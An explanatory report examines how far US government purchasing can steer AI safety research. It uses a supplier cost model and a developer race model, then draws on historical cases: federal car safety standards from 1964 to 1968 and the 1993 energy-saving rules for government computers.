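# How far government purchasing can steer AI safety research and development

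## How governments buy, and why a budget might limit their influence

AI safety research is work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliable, controllable, secure and testable, rather than more capable. One researcher might write tests for whether a chatbot will help a user build a weapon. Another might look for ways to keep a software agent inside the network its operator assigned, or try to work out from a model's internal calculations why it gave a particular answer. Many of these researchers work for companies that develop the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work at universities, non-profit groups and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

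Governments are both funders and customers of AI safety research and development. Procurement is buying by a public body under contract, including contracts for research. Grants are not procurement, because the recipient gets money for a line of research and owes the government no product or service in return. US federal agencies committed about $793 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2025, according to *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Very little of that money went to AI, and it is not obvious that such a small share can influence AI safety research at all.

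To steer research, a purchase has to change which research people do, or which safety features products have, compared with what would have happened without it. This is a demanding test because a government can put a safety clause into a contract without changing anything the supplier does. It can also get a safer product that relies on research the supplier finished years earlier, or pay for new research that makes systems more powerful but no safer.

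### Four ways to act on research

A government can pay for research directly, with money that comes in advance and is paid whether or not the research succeeds. Economists call this push funding. University grants and research contracts with companies both work this way, although only the contracts count as procurement. The government picks the topic and bears the risk of failure.

A government can also use pull funding, which pays only for a result that meets a stated test, so researchers bear the risk of failure. Pull funding includes prizes and advance market commitments, which are binding promises to buy a future product that meets a set specification, or to top up its price. Someone has to write the test before the product exists, which is manageable for a vaccine but much harder for a property like controllability.

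A purchase condition is a requirement that a product or supplier must meet before the government will buy. In *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Doty and Sarkesian (2021) describe where such a condition enters the American purchasing process. An agency identifies a need, publishes a request for proposals, takes bids until a closing date and may then sign a contract with the winner. Bidders must meet the quality standards in the law and any safety and performance requirements the agency wrote into its request. A condition can therefore be written into a single request or into the procurement code, where it applies to many purchases. Doty and Sarkesian suggest audits of the model, disclosure of the training data and statements on privacy as possible conditions.

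The wording of these rules affects what suppliers develop. Doty and Sarkesian write that until December 2018, federal rules generally required agencies to award contracts to the lowest qualifying bidder, even for information technology. A company that spent money on safety features nobody had asked for only raised its own bid. They also cite US Customs and Border Protection, which could not explain the failure rates of a biometric recognition system it had bought, because the vendor regarded the technology as proprietary.

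Lastly, a government can refuse to buy from a supplier at all. Sometimes it also requires its contractors to stop using that supplier's products in their own work.

### Three kinds of spending limit

A limit on government spending may mean any of three caps. The total budget is the amount the legislature has voted. A contract's ceiling value is the most an agency may pay under that contract, such as the $200 million ceiling on the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic. A legal maximum price is the most an agency may pay for a single item, such as a car, however many it buys.

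A headline about a large AI contract may describe money that no agency ever spends, because a contract's ceiling can far exceed the amount agencies commit. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found 1,743 new federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Their potential value, the total if agencies used every contract to the full, was $91.8 billion. Agencies had obligated, or legally committed, $7.2 billion, about eight cents for each dollar of potential value.

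A maximum price works differently from the other two caps. If the law fixes the price per car, an agency with plenty of money left in its budget can buy more cars, but it cannot openly pay a supplier a little more for a safer one.

### The budget argument

The argument for expecting little from public purchasing runs like this:

1. Suppliers respond to profit.
2. The government supplies profit only through what it spends.
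3. The government's share of AI sales is small.
4. Therefore its influence on suppliers is small.

The claim that suppliers respond to profit is a fair simplification. It fits Anthropic less neatly because the company is a public benefit corporation, with a legal duty to balance its investors' profits against the benefit of humanity, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* explains. But Anthropic still needs paying customers to cover its computing bills. A bigger gap in the argument is that it covers only companies that sell things. A university group funded by grants has no sales, so the government's influence depends on how large the public grant is relative to the group's other funding.

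People who favour using purchasing to steer AI have often disputed the claim that the government is a small customer. Doty and Sarkesian pointed to more than $20.7 billion of federal spending on information technology, software and engineering services in fiscal year 2019, and inferred that stricter conditions might push the largest technology companies towards better practices. That total covers far more than AI, and they also cite a finding that agencies had built in-house 53% of the AI they used, where no purchase condition applies. Gutierrez, in *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, likewise describes governments as "large customers" who can design incentives for responsible AI. Both essays rely on the idea that influence comes from the size of the purchases, though Gutierrez adds that governments can also have influence without spending money,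 by promoting norms that others then adopt.

Gutierrez's data suggest that few governments were trying to steer AI development through procurement. He and Gary Marchant gathered 634 sets of non-binding AI principles, strategies and guidelines issued between 2001 and 2019, and Gutierrez found 86 statements about procurement in them. He assigned each statement up to two purposes: 66% were meant to improve the buying process itself, 30% to produce more guidelines, 27% to protect rights and 17% to speed up the technology. His categories did not include safety research.

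If the government is a small customer, the argument that its budget limits its influence depends on the second premise, that spending is its only source of influence. That premise could be false for several reasons. Private customers may come to want what the government demanded. A supplier that loses the government's business may lose other customers too. And a company that has done the research for one customer may find it cheapest to give everyone the benefit. Past government purchases of cars, computers, chips and vaccines provide evidence mainly about this premise, because in each case the public buyer had a limited budget and the effects on other customers can be studied.

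### Federal AI spending beside the developers' revenue

The claim about market share can be roughly checked. The buyer's share is the government's purchases as a fraction of a supplier's or a market's total sales. Recent sales figures are available for two developers. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The OpenAI figure comes from an unnamed source, and the two companies have calculated revenue differently, according to the report. Their combined revenue was about $27 billion for the quarter, or $108 billion at a yearly rate.

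The federal total for AI depends heavily on what one counts. Besides the keyword search by Denford and colleagues, the market analyst Deltek has published two counts. Its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) put AI contract obligations at $5.6 billion over three fiscal years. Its *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* found $20.9 billion for programmes related to AI and machine learning in the Defense Department's budget request for research, testing and procurement.

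| Source | What the count covers | Average per year | As a share of $108 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deltek | AI contract obligations, fiscal years 2022–2024 | $1.9 billion | 2% |
| Denford and colleagues | Obligations on new contracts that mention AI, September 2023–March 2026 | $2.9 billion | 3% |
| Deltek | Defence budget request for AI-related programmes, fiscal year 2025 | $20.9 billion | 19% |

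None of these percentages is the government's true share of the two companies' sales. They overstate it because much of the money goes to other firms. Denford and colleagues list Booz Allen Hamilton, Palantir and Accenture Federal Services among the large vendors that had entered the market by the time of their 2024 study. Two other problems make the percentages too low. A keyword search misses any contract that includes AI without mentioning it, and an average over two and a half years understates a rate that was rising fast. The counts also disagree where they overlap. Denford and colleagues found only $675 million of obligations for the 20 months to September 2023, which works out to less than a quarter of the monthly rate in Deltek's figures for 2022–2024. The $20.9 billion is a request, and it includes whole programmes in which AI may be a modest part.

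Federal purchases would still be a small share of revenue even if agencies had spent every dollar in the Denford count at Anthropic. At the count's average rate, they would have spent about $2.2 billion there in the first nine months of 2026, which is under 7% of Anthropic's revenue of roughly $33 billion. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports that no single customer accounted for more than 10% of the company's revenue in those months, though that bound is loose because 48% of the revenue came through cloud providers. The $108 billion figure may also be a little low. OpenAI's third-quarter total implies annualised revenue of $40 billion, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts it at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. Using the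 higher figure would shrink the federal share a little further.

The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of the potential value of the AI contracts that Denford and colleagues found. The Department of Health and Human Services had $138 million and the space agency NASA $45 million, so a condition set by a civilian agency alone would cover almost none of that value. The government's share is small mainly because of how little Congress and the agencies have assigned to AI, rather than because of the size of the total budget. Annual AI obligations are $2.9 billion, less than 0.4% of the $793 billion in federal contracting. That total is about seven times the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so Congress and the agencies could make the government a large AI customer if they chose to.

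### The supplier's decision

A small share settles the question only if spending is the whole of the government's influence, and a simple formula helps to see when it is. Suppose a company sells one product to everyone, and the government announces that it will buy only if the product has a certain safety feature. Adding the feature to the whole line pays if

**mG + V + E ≥ F + cN**

The left side is what the company gains by complying and the right side is what complying costs. The numbers in the table are invented.

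| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G | Government spending on the product | $15 million |
| m | Profit margin, before the cost of complying | 20% |
| V | Extra profit from private customers because of the feature | $0, then $8 million |
| E | Profit on other business that the company would lose if excluded | $0 |
| F | One-off cost of developing the feature | $0.5 million |
| c | Added cost of the feature per unit | $10 |
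| N | All units sold | 1,000,000 |
| n | Units sold to the government | 10,000 |
| S | Extra cost of running a separate government version | $12 million |

The margin m is measured on additional sales, so it can be good even in a company that loses money overall. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Daily Sabah, but a profitable contract would still have been worth having.

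In the example, the company makes a 20% profit on the government's $15 million of spending, or $3 million. The feature costs $0.5 million to develop and $10 million to put into a million units. If private customers do not care about it, the company would lose $7.5 million by complying, so it declines and gives up the government as a customer. If they value the feature enough to bring in another $8 million of profit, the company comes out $0.5 million ahead and adds the feature for everyone, even though government spending is the same.

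The company could instead build a special version for the government and leave its ordinary product unchanged. It would then pay the unit cost on only n units, but it would earn no V and would bear the cost S of a second production line, separate testing and separate support. The separate version is less profitable than changing the whole line when c(N − n) − V is below S. With V at zero, the left side is $9.9 million, below the $12 million that separation costs, and the special version would lose $9.6 million. The company therefore either changes the whole line or declines the sale. If S were only $1 million, the special version would earn $1.4 million, more than the $0.5 million from changing the whole line even when private customers would pay for the feature. In that case, only the government gets the safe product. This is a real concern for software, since a supplier may be able to create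 a government version by changing some settings.

The budget caps only mG. The total budget and the contract ceiling both limit G. A legal maximum price stops the government from making the condition worthwhile by paying more per unit. In the example, with V at zero, the government would have to pay $750 more than the $1,500 price for each of its 10,000 units. Without a price increase, it would have to raise its spending from $15 million to $52.5 million to get the same result.

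Whether V undermines the budget argument depends on where V comes from. Suppose private customers would have paid the extra $8 million regardless of what the government did. The company would not have added the feature for them alone, because 990,000 units would cost $9.9 million plus development, and it would lose $2.4 million. The government's order changes the decision, but it can do so only when V is between $7.5 million and $10.4 million. Below that range the company declines even with the order, and above it the company would have added the feature anyway. The width of the range is mG − cn, or $2.9 million, which is the government's profit contribution less the cost of its own units. The budget argument is close to right here, because a small purchase can make up only a small shortfall. It fails when the purchase itself creates V, for example because the government's test gives private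 buyers information they lacked, or because its specification becomes the one everybody asks for.

There is some reason to expect this for AI. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) treat procurement as one of four market mechanisms that could reward safer development, alongside insurance, auditing and due diligence. They argue that uncertainty about risk keeps large companies from adopting AI. In their account, a buyer values an AI system at its expected return minus a penalty, which is the buyer's risk aversion multiplied by the spread of possible outcomes. Anything that narrows the spread, such as a credible test, raises what a cautious customer will pay. But the expected return is the customer's own, and Tomei and colleagues note that it leaves out harm to third parties unless someone deliberately adds it. So V may be large for a model that makes fewer accounting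 errors and close to zero for one that is less likely to help a stranger attack a power grid. V can be negative if the feature makes the product slower or more likely to refuse requests.

E can influence a company even if the government spends nothing. In the example, with no extra demand from private customers, the company would comply if exclusion threatened $7.5 million of its other profit. If everyone pays the same price, that is the profit on about 2.5% of its private sales. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic described the president's February 2026 order that federal agencies stop using its models, and the Defense Department's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. It warned of "material revenue losses or business disruptions" and said the government's attitude could affect its commercial customers and partners, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt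 actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report. Prospectuses often list even unlikely risks, so the warning is weak evidence about the size of E. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but what it would have been without the designation is unknown.

The unit cost c may be very low for AI safety work. A better training method costs money to invent, but using it in every copy of the model adds no further cost. When c is zero, the condition becomes mG + V + E ≥ F, which doesn't depend on the number of units sold or the government's share of them. The profit on the contract then only has to cover the research. In the example, $15 million of purchases would pay for up to $3 million of research, whether the government were 1% of the market or 0.1%. Safety measures that run each time someone uses the model, such as a second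 model that checks every answer, do have a unit cost, so for those a larger private market again weakens the government's influence.

### Subsidies in a race between developers

The formula does not account for the supplier's rivals. An AI developer that spends on safety has less to spend on performance, and a competitor may overtake it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this competition to examine how outside funding affects safety.

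In their model several developers race to build a powerful AI system. Each buys computing power, or compute, and divides it between performance and safety. The amount that a developer spends on performance, Xₚ, and on safety, Xₛ, produces performance p and safety s as follows:

p = B · Xₚ^β  
s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly results grow with compute. The important parameter is θ. When it is positive, a more powerful system is harder to make safe, and a higher θ makes the trade-off steeper. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. If its safety level is s, its chance of not causing a disaster is s/(1 + s), so a level of 9 means 90%. The winner gets a prize of 1 if no disaster happens. If one does, nobody gets the prize and each developer i loses dᵢ. In the basic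 version any developer can cause the disaster, and in a variant only the winner can. Jensen and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no developer would gain by changing only its own.

When developers are identical, making compute cheaper for everyone lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β. This is because multiplying both kinds of spending by some factor multiplies safety by that factor to the power α − θβ, which is then negative. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, doubling all spending lowers a safety level of 9 to about 7.6, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 90% to 88%. If θ is 0.5 instead, the safety level rises to 10.7.

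The result most relevant to a rich government comes from subsidizing only one developer. As long as developers lose something in a disaster, the probability of a safe outcome can be brought as close to 1 as one likes by making that developer's compute cheap enough. Its rivals become practically unable to compete, so it no longer has to put everything into performance and can invest heavily in safety. On this view, a government with a large enough budget could buy any level of safety it wanted.

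A capped subsidy has quite different effects. Jensen and colleagues held one developer's compute price at 1 and lowered the other's. Unless θ was quite low, safety fell at first and recovered only when the subsidy became very large, because a modest discount lets the favoured developer expand while its rival stays in contention. In further runs, they halved the price of compute for one developer or both. When one developer was twice as productive as the other and θ was high, subsidising the productive one was better than subsidising its rival or both, but no subsidy was better still. Subsidising the more cautious developer did not reliably help either, unless its rival was far more careless. The rival may cut corners to keep up, and the cautious developer may be unable to compensate.

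So the model partly supports the budget argument, but it also implies that a small sum may do harm. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six computing partners over a decade. Half of that, spread evenly, would be $25 billion a year, nearly nine times the annual federal AI obligations counted by Denford and colleagues. Jensen and colleagues found that a subsidy could backfire even at half price, which was their moderate case.

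Jensen and colleagues solved the model on a computer for many combinations of parameters, and they describe the results as robust observations about the model, not mathematical proofs. The model assumes that everyone knows everyone else's situation, that compute is the only input, that no developer enters or leaves the race, and that safety grows with compute in the same regular way as performance. They concede that there is much less evidence for this pattern in safety than in performance. The guarantee of near-perfect safety also requires a fixed prize. If a developer gained from a stronger system even without rivals, it would keep spending on performance, and the guarantee would no longer strictly hold. A purchase also resembles this subsidy only loosely, because ordinary contract revenue does not make the next unit of compute cheaper.

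The subsidy also has no conditions attached, which is the feature a public buyer could most easily change. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, which summarises a follow-up paper by the same three researchers, compares three alternatives: a subsidy that developers can use only for safety research, a subsidy on all spending that is open only to developers whose plans an outside auditor certifies as meeting a safety threshold, and a penalty for developers who miss the threshold. All three promote safety better than an unrestricted compute discount. The certified subsidy and the penalty can be significantly more effective than the safety-only subsidy, both in cost and in the safety they produce. The certified subsidy also avoids much of the problem with picking a favourite, because a developer qualifies only if it will still meet the threshold after receiving the money.

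In public buying, a safety-only subsidy is close to a research grant, a certified subsidy to a contract with a purchase condition, and a penalty to exclusion from contracts. The penalty is least limited by a budget, and developers might even welcome it. Each may prefer that all of them play safe, yet cut corners for fear that the others will, and a penalty on everyone reduces that fear. But the certified subsidy and the penalty both assume an outside auditor who can tell a safe plan from an unsafe one. Hickok (2026) points out in Lawfare that the US rules on unbiased AI, which the White House budget office issued in December 2025, let vendors evaluate themselves.

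## Safety standards for cars bought by the US government, 1964–1968

In 1964 the US Congress tried to make cars safer by setting requirements for the ones the government bought. *Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred federal agencies from buying passenger vehicles without the safety devices required by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys cars and other supplies for much of the federal government. The law exempted vehicles designed for combat or field training and did not apply to cars sold to other buyers. Yet by the autumn of 1966 carmakers were fitting several of the devices to most new cars, and in January 1968 national standards based largely on the GSA's took effect for the whole market.

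The government was a very small customer, and the law barred it from paying more than $1,500 for a sedan. If the budget argument were right, carmakers would have had little reason to change their ordinary cars for the government.

### The seventeen devices

Kenneth Roberts, an Alabama congressman who had begun hearings on car safety in 1956, sponsored the purchase law. A 1949 law had already given the GSA the power to write safety specifications. But the agency had asked only for equipment that manufacturers already offered as standard or optional, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024), part of a history of federal road safety policy. The new law gave the GSA a year to publish standards, which would take effect one year and ninety days after publication.

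The GSA published them on 30 June 1965. They took effect on 28 September 1966, according to the catalogue entry for the Federal Supply Service's *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965), in time for the 1967 models. They covered sedans, station wagons, buses and light trucks, and they required 17 items:

| Purpose | Items |
|---|---|
| Protecting people in a crash | Seat belt anchorages; padded dashboard and visors; recessed instruments and controls; impact-absorbing steering wheel and column; safety door latches and hinges; seat anchorages; safety glass |
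| Avoiding a crash | Four-way flasher; dual braking system; standard order of automatic gear positions; windscreen wipers and washers; glare-reducing surfaces; tyres and safety rims; reversing lights; outside mirror |
| Other | Standard bumper heights; exhaust emission control |

In a 1976 review of car safety standards, GAO found that existing standards from bodies such as the Society of Automotive Engineers and the National Bureau of Standards played a major part in shaping many of the GSA's standards. Some of the GSA's standards were short, and the Federal Supply Service's *Padded instrument panel and visors for automotive vehicles* (1965) fits on a single page.

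The steering column was a harder engineering problem. A rigid column can impale the driver in a head-on crash, so the GSA wanted one that gave way and absorbed the impact. The later national standard was a rewrite of the GSA's, according to *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978), a study for the federal road safety agency. The national standard limited the force on the chest to 2,500 pounds in a test where a body hits the steering assembly at 15 miles per hour, and it let carmakers choose how to pass.

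### How small a customer the government was

The government's share of the car market was probably below 1%, but the evidence is thin because it covers one order and gives no total for the year. Heinz Abersfeller, who ran the GSA's Federal Supply Service, told a Senate subcommittee in early 1968 about a recent order of 3,177 sedans for about $4.5 million. His testimony appears in *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales* (Walberg, 1968), a trade magazine column that draws on a Wall Street Journal report.

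Sales totals in the GAO review imply that Americans bought about nine million cars a year at the time. The order was therefore about 0.035% of a year's sales, and the government would have had to place about 28 such orders a year to reach 1%.

Even if the government had bought 1% of the cars sold, carmakers' profit on those sales could not have paid for the new safety equipment. GAO collected cost estimates from the three largest American carmakers. By its figures, the safety features added in the 1967 model year cost about $34 per car, or about $290 million across the roughly 8.5 million cars sold that year. At $1,500 each, 1% of those cars would have cost the government about $128 million, most of which would have gone toward building them.

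A carmaker could have limited the expense by fitting the devices only to government cars. That would have been easy for an outside mirror, but the cost of a separate version in the supplier's formula was high for a steering column or braking system. For those devices, it was cheaper to change every car or give up the government's business.

### What carmakers fitted, and when

In *Report From the Editor*, Lewis (1965) told fleet managers in March that Chrysler would make rear seat belts standard on 1 April 1965, and that Ford and American Motors would follow with their 1966 models. The belts would add $15 to $23 to the price, and buyers could order cars without them. These announcements came six months after the purchase law and four months before the GSA published its list, which required anchorages but not the belts themselves.

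General Motors then made six optional safety items standard on all its 1966 cars, including rear seat belts and padded dashboards and visors. Time's *Autos* attributed the decision to pressure from Congress. Padding was on the GSA's list, but the 1966 models went on sale about a year before the GSA could require it.

The 1967 models fit the purchase rule more closely. Time reported that General Motors announced in 1966 that all of its 1967 models would have a collapsible steering column and independent front and rear brakes. By that autumn, according to Time, almost all 1967 models from American manufacturers had dual brakes, collapsible columns, four-way flashers and extra padding as standard equipment. All of these features were on the GSA's list, which first applied to the 1967 model year. Time may have overstated how common the collapsible column was, because Bunch and Kubacki credit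 only two manufacturers with using it before national regulation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1964 | Purchase law |
| March 1965 | Announcements of standard rear belts; Senate hearings on traffic safety begin |
| June 1965 | GSA publishes its 17 standards |
| November 1965 | Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* appears |
| March 1966 | President Johnson proposes national standards; General Motors admits to investigating Nader |
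| September 1966 | National safety law signed; GSA standards take effect; 1967 models go on sale |
| February 1967 | Government adopts the national steering column standard |
| January 1968 | First national standards take effect |

### Why the devices spread

Customer demand is a weak explanation. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) recounts that Ford marketed a car with many safety features in 1956, and that the industry dropped safety from its advertising when the car failed to sell. Bunch and Kubacki found that before 1966 carmakers generally thought safety depressed sales and that the public would not pay for it. Even if the carmakers were wrong about their customers, this belief would have guided their decisions.

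State laws account for front seat belts but not for the brakes and steering columns of 1967, because the laws required only belts. Illinois was the first state to require them, starting with 1961 models, and about 30 other states had followed by the 1966 model year, according to GAO. By then, selling cars without front belts would have been difficult almost anywhere.

The book by Nader, a young lawyer, came too late to start carmakers' work on new safety devices, although it is the best-known explanation for them. It attacked the industry for selling dangerous cars, and appeared after the 1966 models had gone on sale and less than a year before the 1967 models did. Carmakers said they needed much longer than that to redesign a car. General Motors hired private detectives to find material that would discredit Nader. When this became public in March 1966, the Senate held a televised hearing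 at which the company's president apologised, and the book became a bestseller. Nader clearly helped to pass the national safety law, and the publicity may have persuaded carmakers to make a nearly finished device standard.

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 also came too late to have legally forced changes to the 1967 cars. President Johnson signed it on 9 September, when some manufacturers were about to show those cars, and it set no requirements for them. Manufacturers may still have made changes because they expected the law. Time described Detroit as trying to stay ahead of the government.

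Carmakers had worried about regulation for years, and by 1965 even one that sold no cars to the government could see it coming. Bunch and Kubacki report that Robert McNamara, then a senior manager at Ford, supported safer designs in the 1950s partly because he thought the government might otherwise intervene. Congress then regulated brake fluid in 1962 and seat belt quality in 1963, according to Rothberg's *The U.S. Government's Automotive Safety Program* (1976). Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened his hearings on traffic safety in March 1965, and his investigation had strong support from both parties, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022).

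The effect of the purchase law is hard to separate from that of carmakers' fear of regulation, because the law itself signaled what Congress wanted. Bunch and Kubacki took the law to show that Congress expected manufacturers to add safety equipment to government cars. Once the GSA published its list, carmakers also knew which devices the government thought reasonable and by what date. A general fear of regulation does not explain why these particular devices arrived together in the 1967 model year, although the carmakers' own development schedules might.

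Most likely, the threat of regulation gave carmakers the motive to add safety features, and the purchase standards helped determine which ones they fitted and when. The amount the government spent on cars mattered very little. The budget argument can fail in this way, but only if the buyer can also make laws and suppliers believe that it will.

### From purchase standards to national standards

The purchase standards had a clearer effect on regulation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) explained in a 1972 letter that the 1966 Act required the government to base its first national standards on existing ones as far as possible. For these, the new safety agency drew mainly on the GSA's standards and a list of proposals from the manufacturers.

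Bunch and Kubacki trace the origin of each of the 22 standards in the first group. Sixteen came from the GSA's standards, including one that the agency combined with a standard from the Society of Automotive Engineers. Two came from that society alone. The other four were a glass standard from the American Standards Association, a seat belt standard from the Department of Commerce, a rule that codified the industry's practice on fitting belts, and a rule on wheel nuts and discs that had no research behind it. Everything on the GSA's first list has a counterpart among the 22 except bumper heights and exhaust control.

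The standards copied from the GSA often matched what carmakers already did. For example, all standard cars already had the required door latches, and the industry had settled on a common order of gear positions. These descriptions may be slightly too favorable to the industry, because Bunch and Kubacki relied on a consultant who had spent years monitoring safety standards for the manufacturers' association. But they are consistent with GAO's finding that the GSA had borrowed heavily from engineering bodies.

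The GSA contributed by turning this material into official requirements before the regulator existed. According to the Levin Center, the administration's original bill would not have required new safety features before the 1970 models, and Ribicoff objected to the delay. Congress set a much faster timetable. According to Bunch and Kubacki, the steering column standard was a rewrite of the GSA's because time was so short. The government proposed it in December 1966 and adopted it two months later.

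Without the purchase law, the regulator could still have used the manufacturers' proposals and the engineers' standards directly, but it would have had more drafting to do and would have depended more on the companies it regulated. The purchase standards therefore probably made the first rules earlier or stricter, though it is impossible to say by how much.

The resulting cars were safer. GAO analysed accident records from North Carolina and New York and found 15% to 25% fewer deaths and serious injuries in 1966–1968 models than in older ones, and 25% to 30% fewer in 1969 and 1970 models. Using several large assumptions, it estimated that the improvements of 1966–1970 had saved about 28,000 lives by 1974. GAO could not isolate the effect of the GSA's rule, and it assumed that changes in how badly people were hurt came mainly from safety standards rather than better roads.

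### The $1,500 limit

By early 1968, the law had barred the government for ten years from paying more than $1,500 for a new sedan. Abersfeller told the senators that this limit was the key problem in the government's car buying. The average price it paid rose from $1,383 in the year to June 1964 to the full $1,500 in the year to June 1967. The government had been buying intermediate-sized cars such as the Chevrolet Chevelle and Ford Fairlane, for which dealers generally paid more than $1,900. According to Walberg, Abersfeller testified that the limit apparently left carmakers little or no profit.

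Safety equipment probably caused part of the $117 rise. GAO's estimates come to about $40 per car for the features introduced on 1966 models and $34 for those introduced on 1967 models. If the government paid for both at cost, they account for $74 of the rise. The 1968 models added roughly another $46, which one law barred the GSA from paying even though another required it to demand the additional equipment.

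Most carmakers responded by not bidding. The GSA usually received three or four bids, but only American Motors bid for the 3,177 sedans. Ribicoff suggested that Ford, General Motors and Chrysler were running an unannounced boycott. They may have been, but each would also have had good reason to refuse on its own, because dealers paid $400 more per car. American Motors was able to supply sedans within the price limit, at about $1,416 each.

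The carmakers' refusal is the strongest evidence that they had not changed their cars to keep the government's business. They were willing to give up that business in 1968 over the price, so they are unlikely to have redesigned millions of cars in 1966 to keep it. The comparison is imperfect because government orders were probably more profitable when the carmakers were planning their 1967 models, but those orders were never large enough to justify the cost of the redesign.

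The price limit did not weaken the safety standards already in force, because by the time of the hearing every new car had to meet the national standards. A carmaker that refused to sell to the government still had to fit the devices. If the GSA's rule had been the only requirement, a carmaker could have avoided it by refusing to sell to the government, and the price limit would have left the government short of cars.

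The limit threatened to make the government's own drivers less safe. Abersfeller said the GSA might ask Congress to raise it but was meanwhile considering compact cars, which cost dealers about $100 less than intermediates. It might also consider foreign cars, although no foreign maker had ever bid. A compact could meet every standard and still protect its driver less well. GAO found that drivers of lighter cars were more likely to be killed or seriously injured in an accident than those of heavier ones.

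A fixed price limit also made it hard for the GSA to go beyond the national standards. In June 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, adopted a study of how the GSA and the Department of Transportation divided the work. The study, *Roles of General Services Administration and Department of Transportation* (1970), recommended that the GSA "again undertake the promulgation of advanced safety standards" for government vehicles. The word "again" suggests that the GSA had stopped setting advanced standards once national ones existed. The price limit may have contributed, but the Board put more emphasis on cooperation and urged the two agencies to carry out an agreement they had made in March 1967.

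The Board wanted to use government cars as a trial for the rest of the market. The GSA would buy cars that exceeded the national standards, and the Department of Transportation would use the experience when it wrote stricter rules for everyone. The GSA could also grade and label cars by safety performance, and the department could consider sharing those grades with private buyers. This plan would have let a small buyer influence the market by producing information, but the GSA would still have had to pay for the safer cars.

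The purchase ban is still law, as the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on acquisition or purchase of motor vehicles by Federal Government* (2002) shows.

### New research or known devices

The purchase law mostly led carmakers to fit devices that already existed. Ford and Chevrolet had sold seat belts and padded dashboards as options on their 1956 cars, according to Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first*. The energy-absorbing steering column took much more research, but nearly all of it came before the law. Studies at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratories had identified it as one of the most valuable improvements a carmaker could make. Bunch and Kubacki report that manufacturers, mainly the Saginaw Steering Division of General Motors, had then spent more than eight years on research and development by the time the government considered a national standard. They must have started by about 1958, six years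 before Congress passed the purchase law.

The timetable also favoured known devices. The GSA's standards took effect 15 months after they were published, which gave carmakers enough time to finish a device and put it into production but not to investigate an unsolved problem. A later national standard for bumpers, which applied to every car, also had a short deadline. Manufacturers met it by attaching off-the-shelf hydraulic shock absorbers, which made the cars about 100 pounds heavier. They found lighter solutions in later years.

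The purchase law may have encouraged General Motors to finish its column sooner or to put it on every model. That would have affected development and benefited drivers, but there is no direct evidence of it. Bunch and Kubacki report that carmakers committed large sums to safety research in the early days of national regulation, after budgeting hardly any money for it before then.

The government generally paid for research it wanted that the industry was not doing. It sponsored most of the work behind the national standard for keeping windscreens in place during a crash. In the 1970s it funded the Experimental Safety Vehicle and Research Safety Vehicle programmes, which Rothberg describes as an attempt to bring about major changes in car safety technology.

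## Energy-saving rules for US government computers

In April 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy personal computers, monitors and printers only if they used little power when idle. By 1995 about three-quarters of the computers sold in the United States met the same standard. In 2001 President George W. Bush added a limit on the power that equipment draws when switched off. The government was a larger customer for computers than it had been for cars, and the required features cost manufacturers almost nothing. The evidence on whether agencies followed the rules is also better than it is for cars, and most of it suggests they did not.

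### The 1993 order

Clinton's order relied on Energy Star, a voluntary labelling programme that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had launched in June 1992. A manufacturer could put the logo on a computer or monitor that dropped to 30 watts or less when nobody was using it. Typical monitors used 50 to 100 watts at full power, according to Berkeley Lab.

Laptops were already getting features like this to save their batteries, but manufacturers saw no demand for them in desktop computers. Energy Star's *Product Retrospective* (2012) says that one large manufacturer had considered a low-power mode for its main products until its marketing department advised against it.

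Executive Order 12845, *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (Federal Register, 1993), made the label a condition of purchase. It gave agencies 180 days to comply but no extra money. Manufacturers had to ship the machines with the low-power feature switched on. An agency could exempt a purchase if no suitable machine was on sale, if the compliant one cost significantly more, or if the agency's work required something else.

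The order did little to check compliance. Koomey, Cramer and colleagues (1995) note in *Efficiency Improvements in U.S. Office Equipment* that manufacturers tested their own products and nobody independently verified the results. Agencies had to send the GSA a yearly report on the exemptions they granted, but an agency that bought a noncompliant machine without granting an exemption had nothing to report. The order also gave outsiders no right to enforce it, so a manufacturer could not use it to sue an agency that bought a rival's inefficient machines.

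### A small customer and a cheap feature

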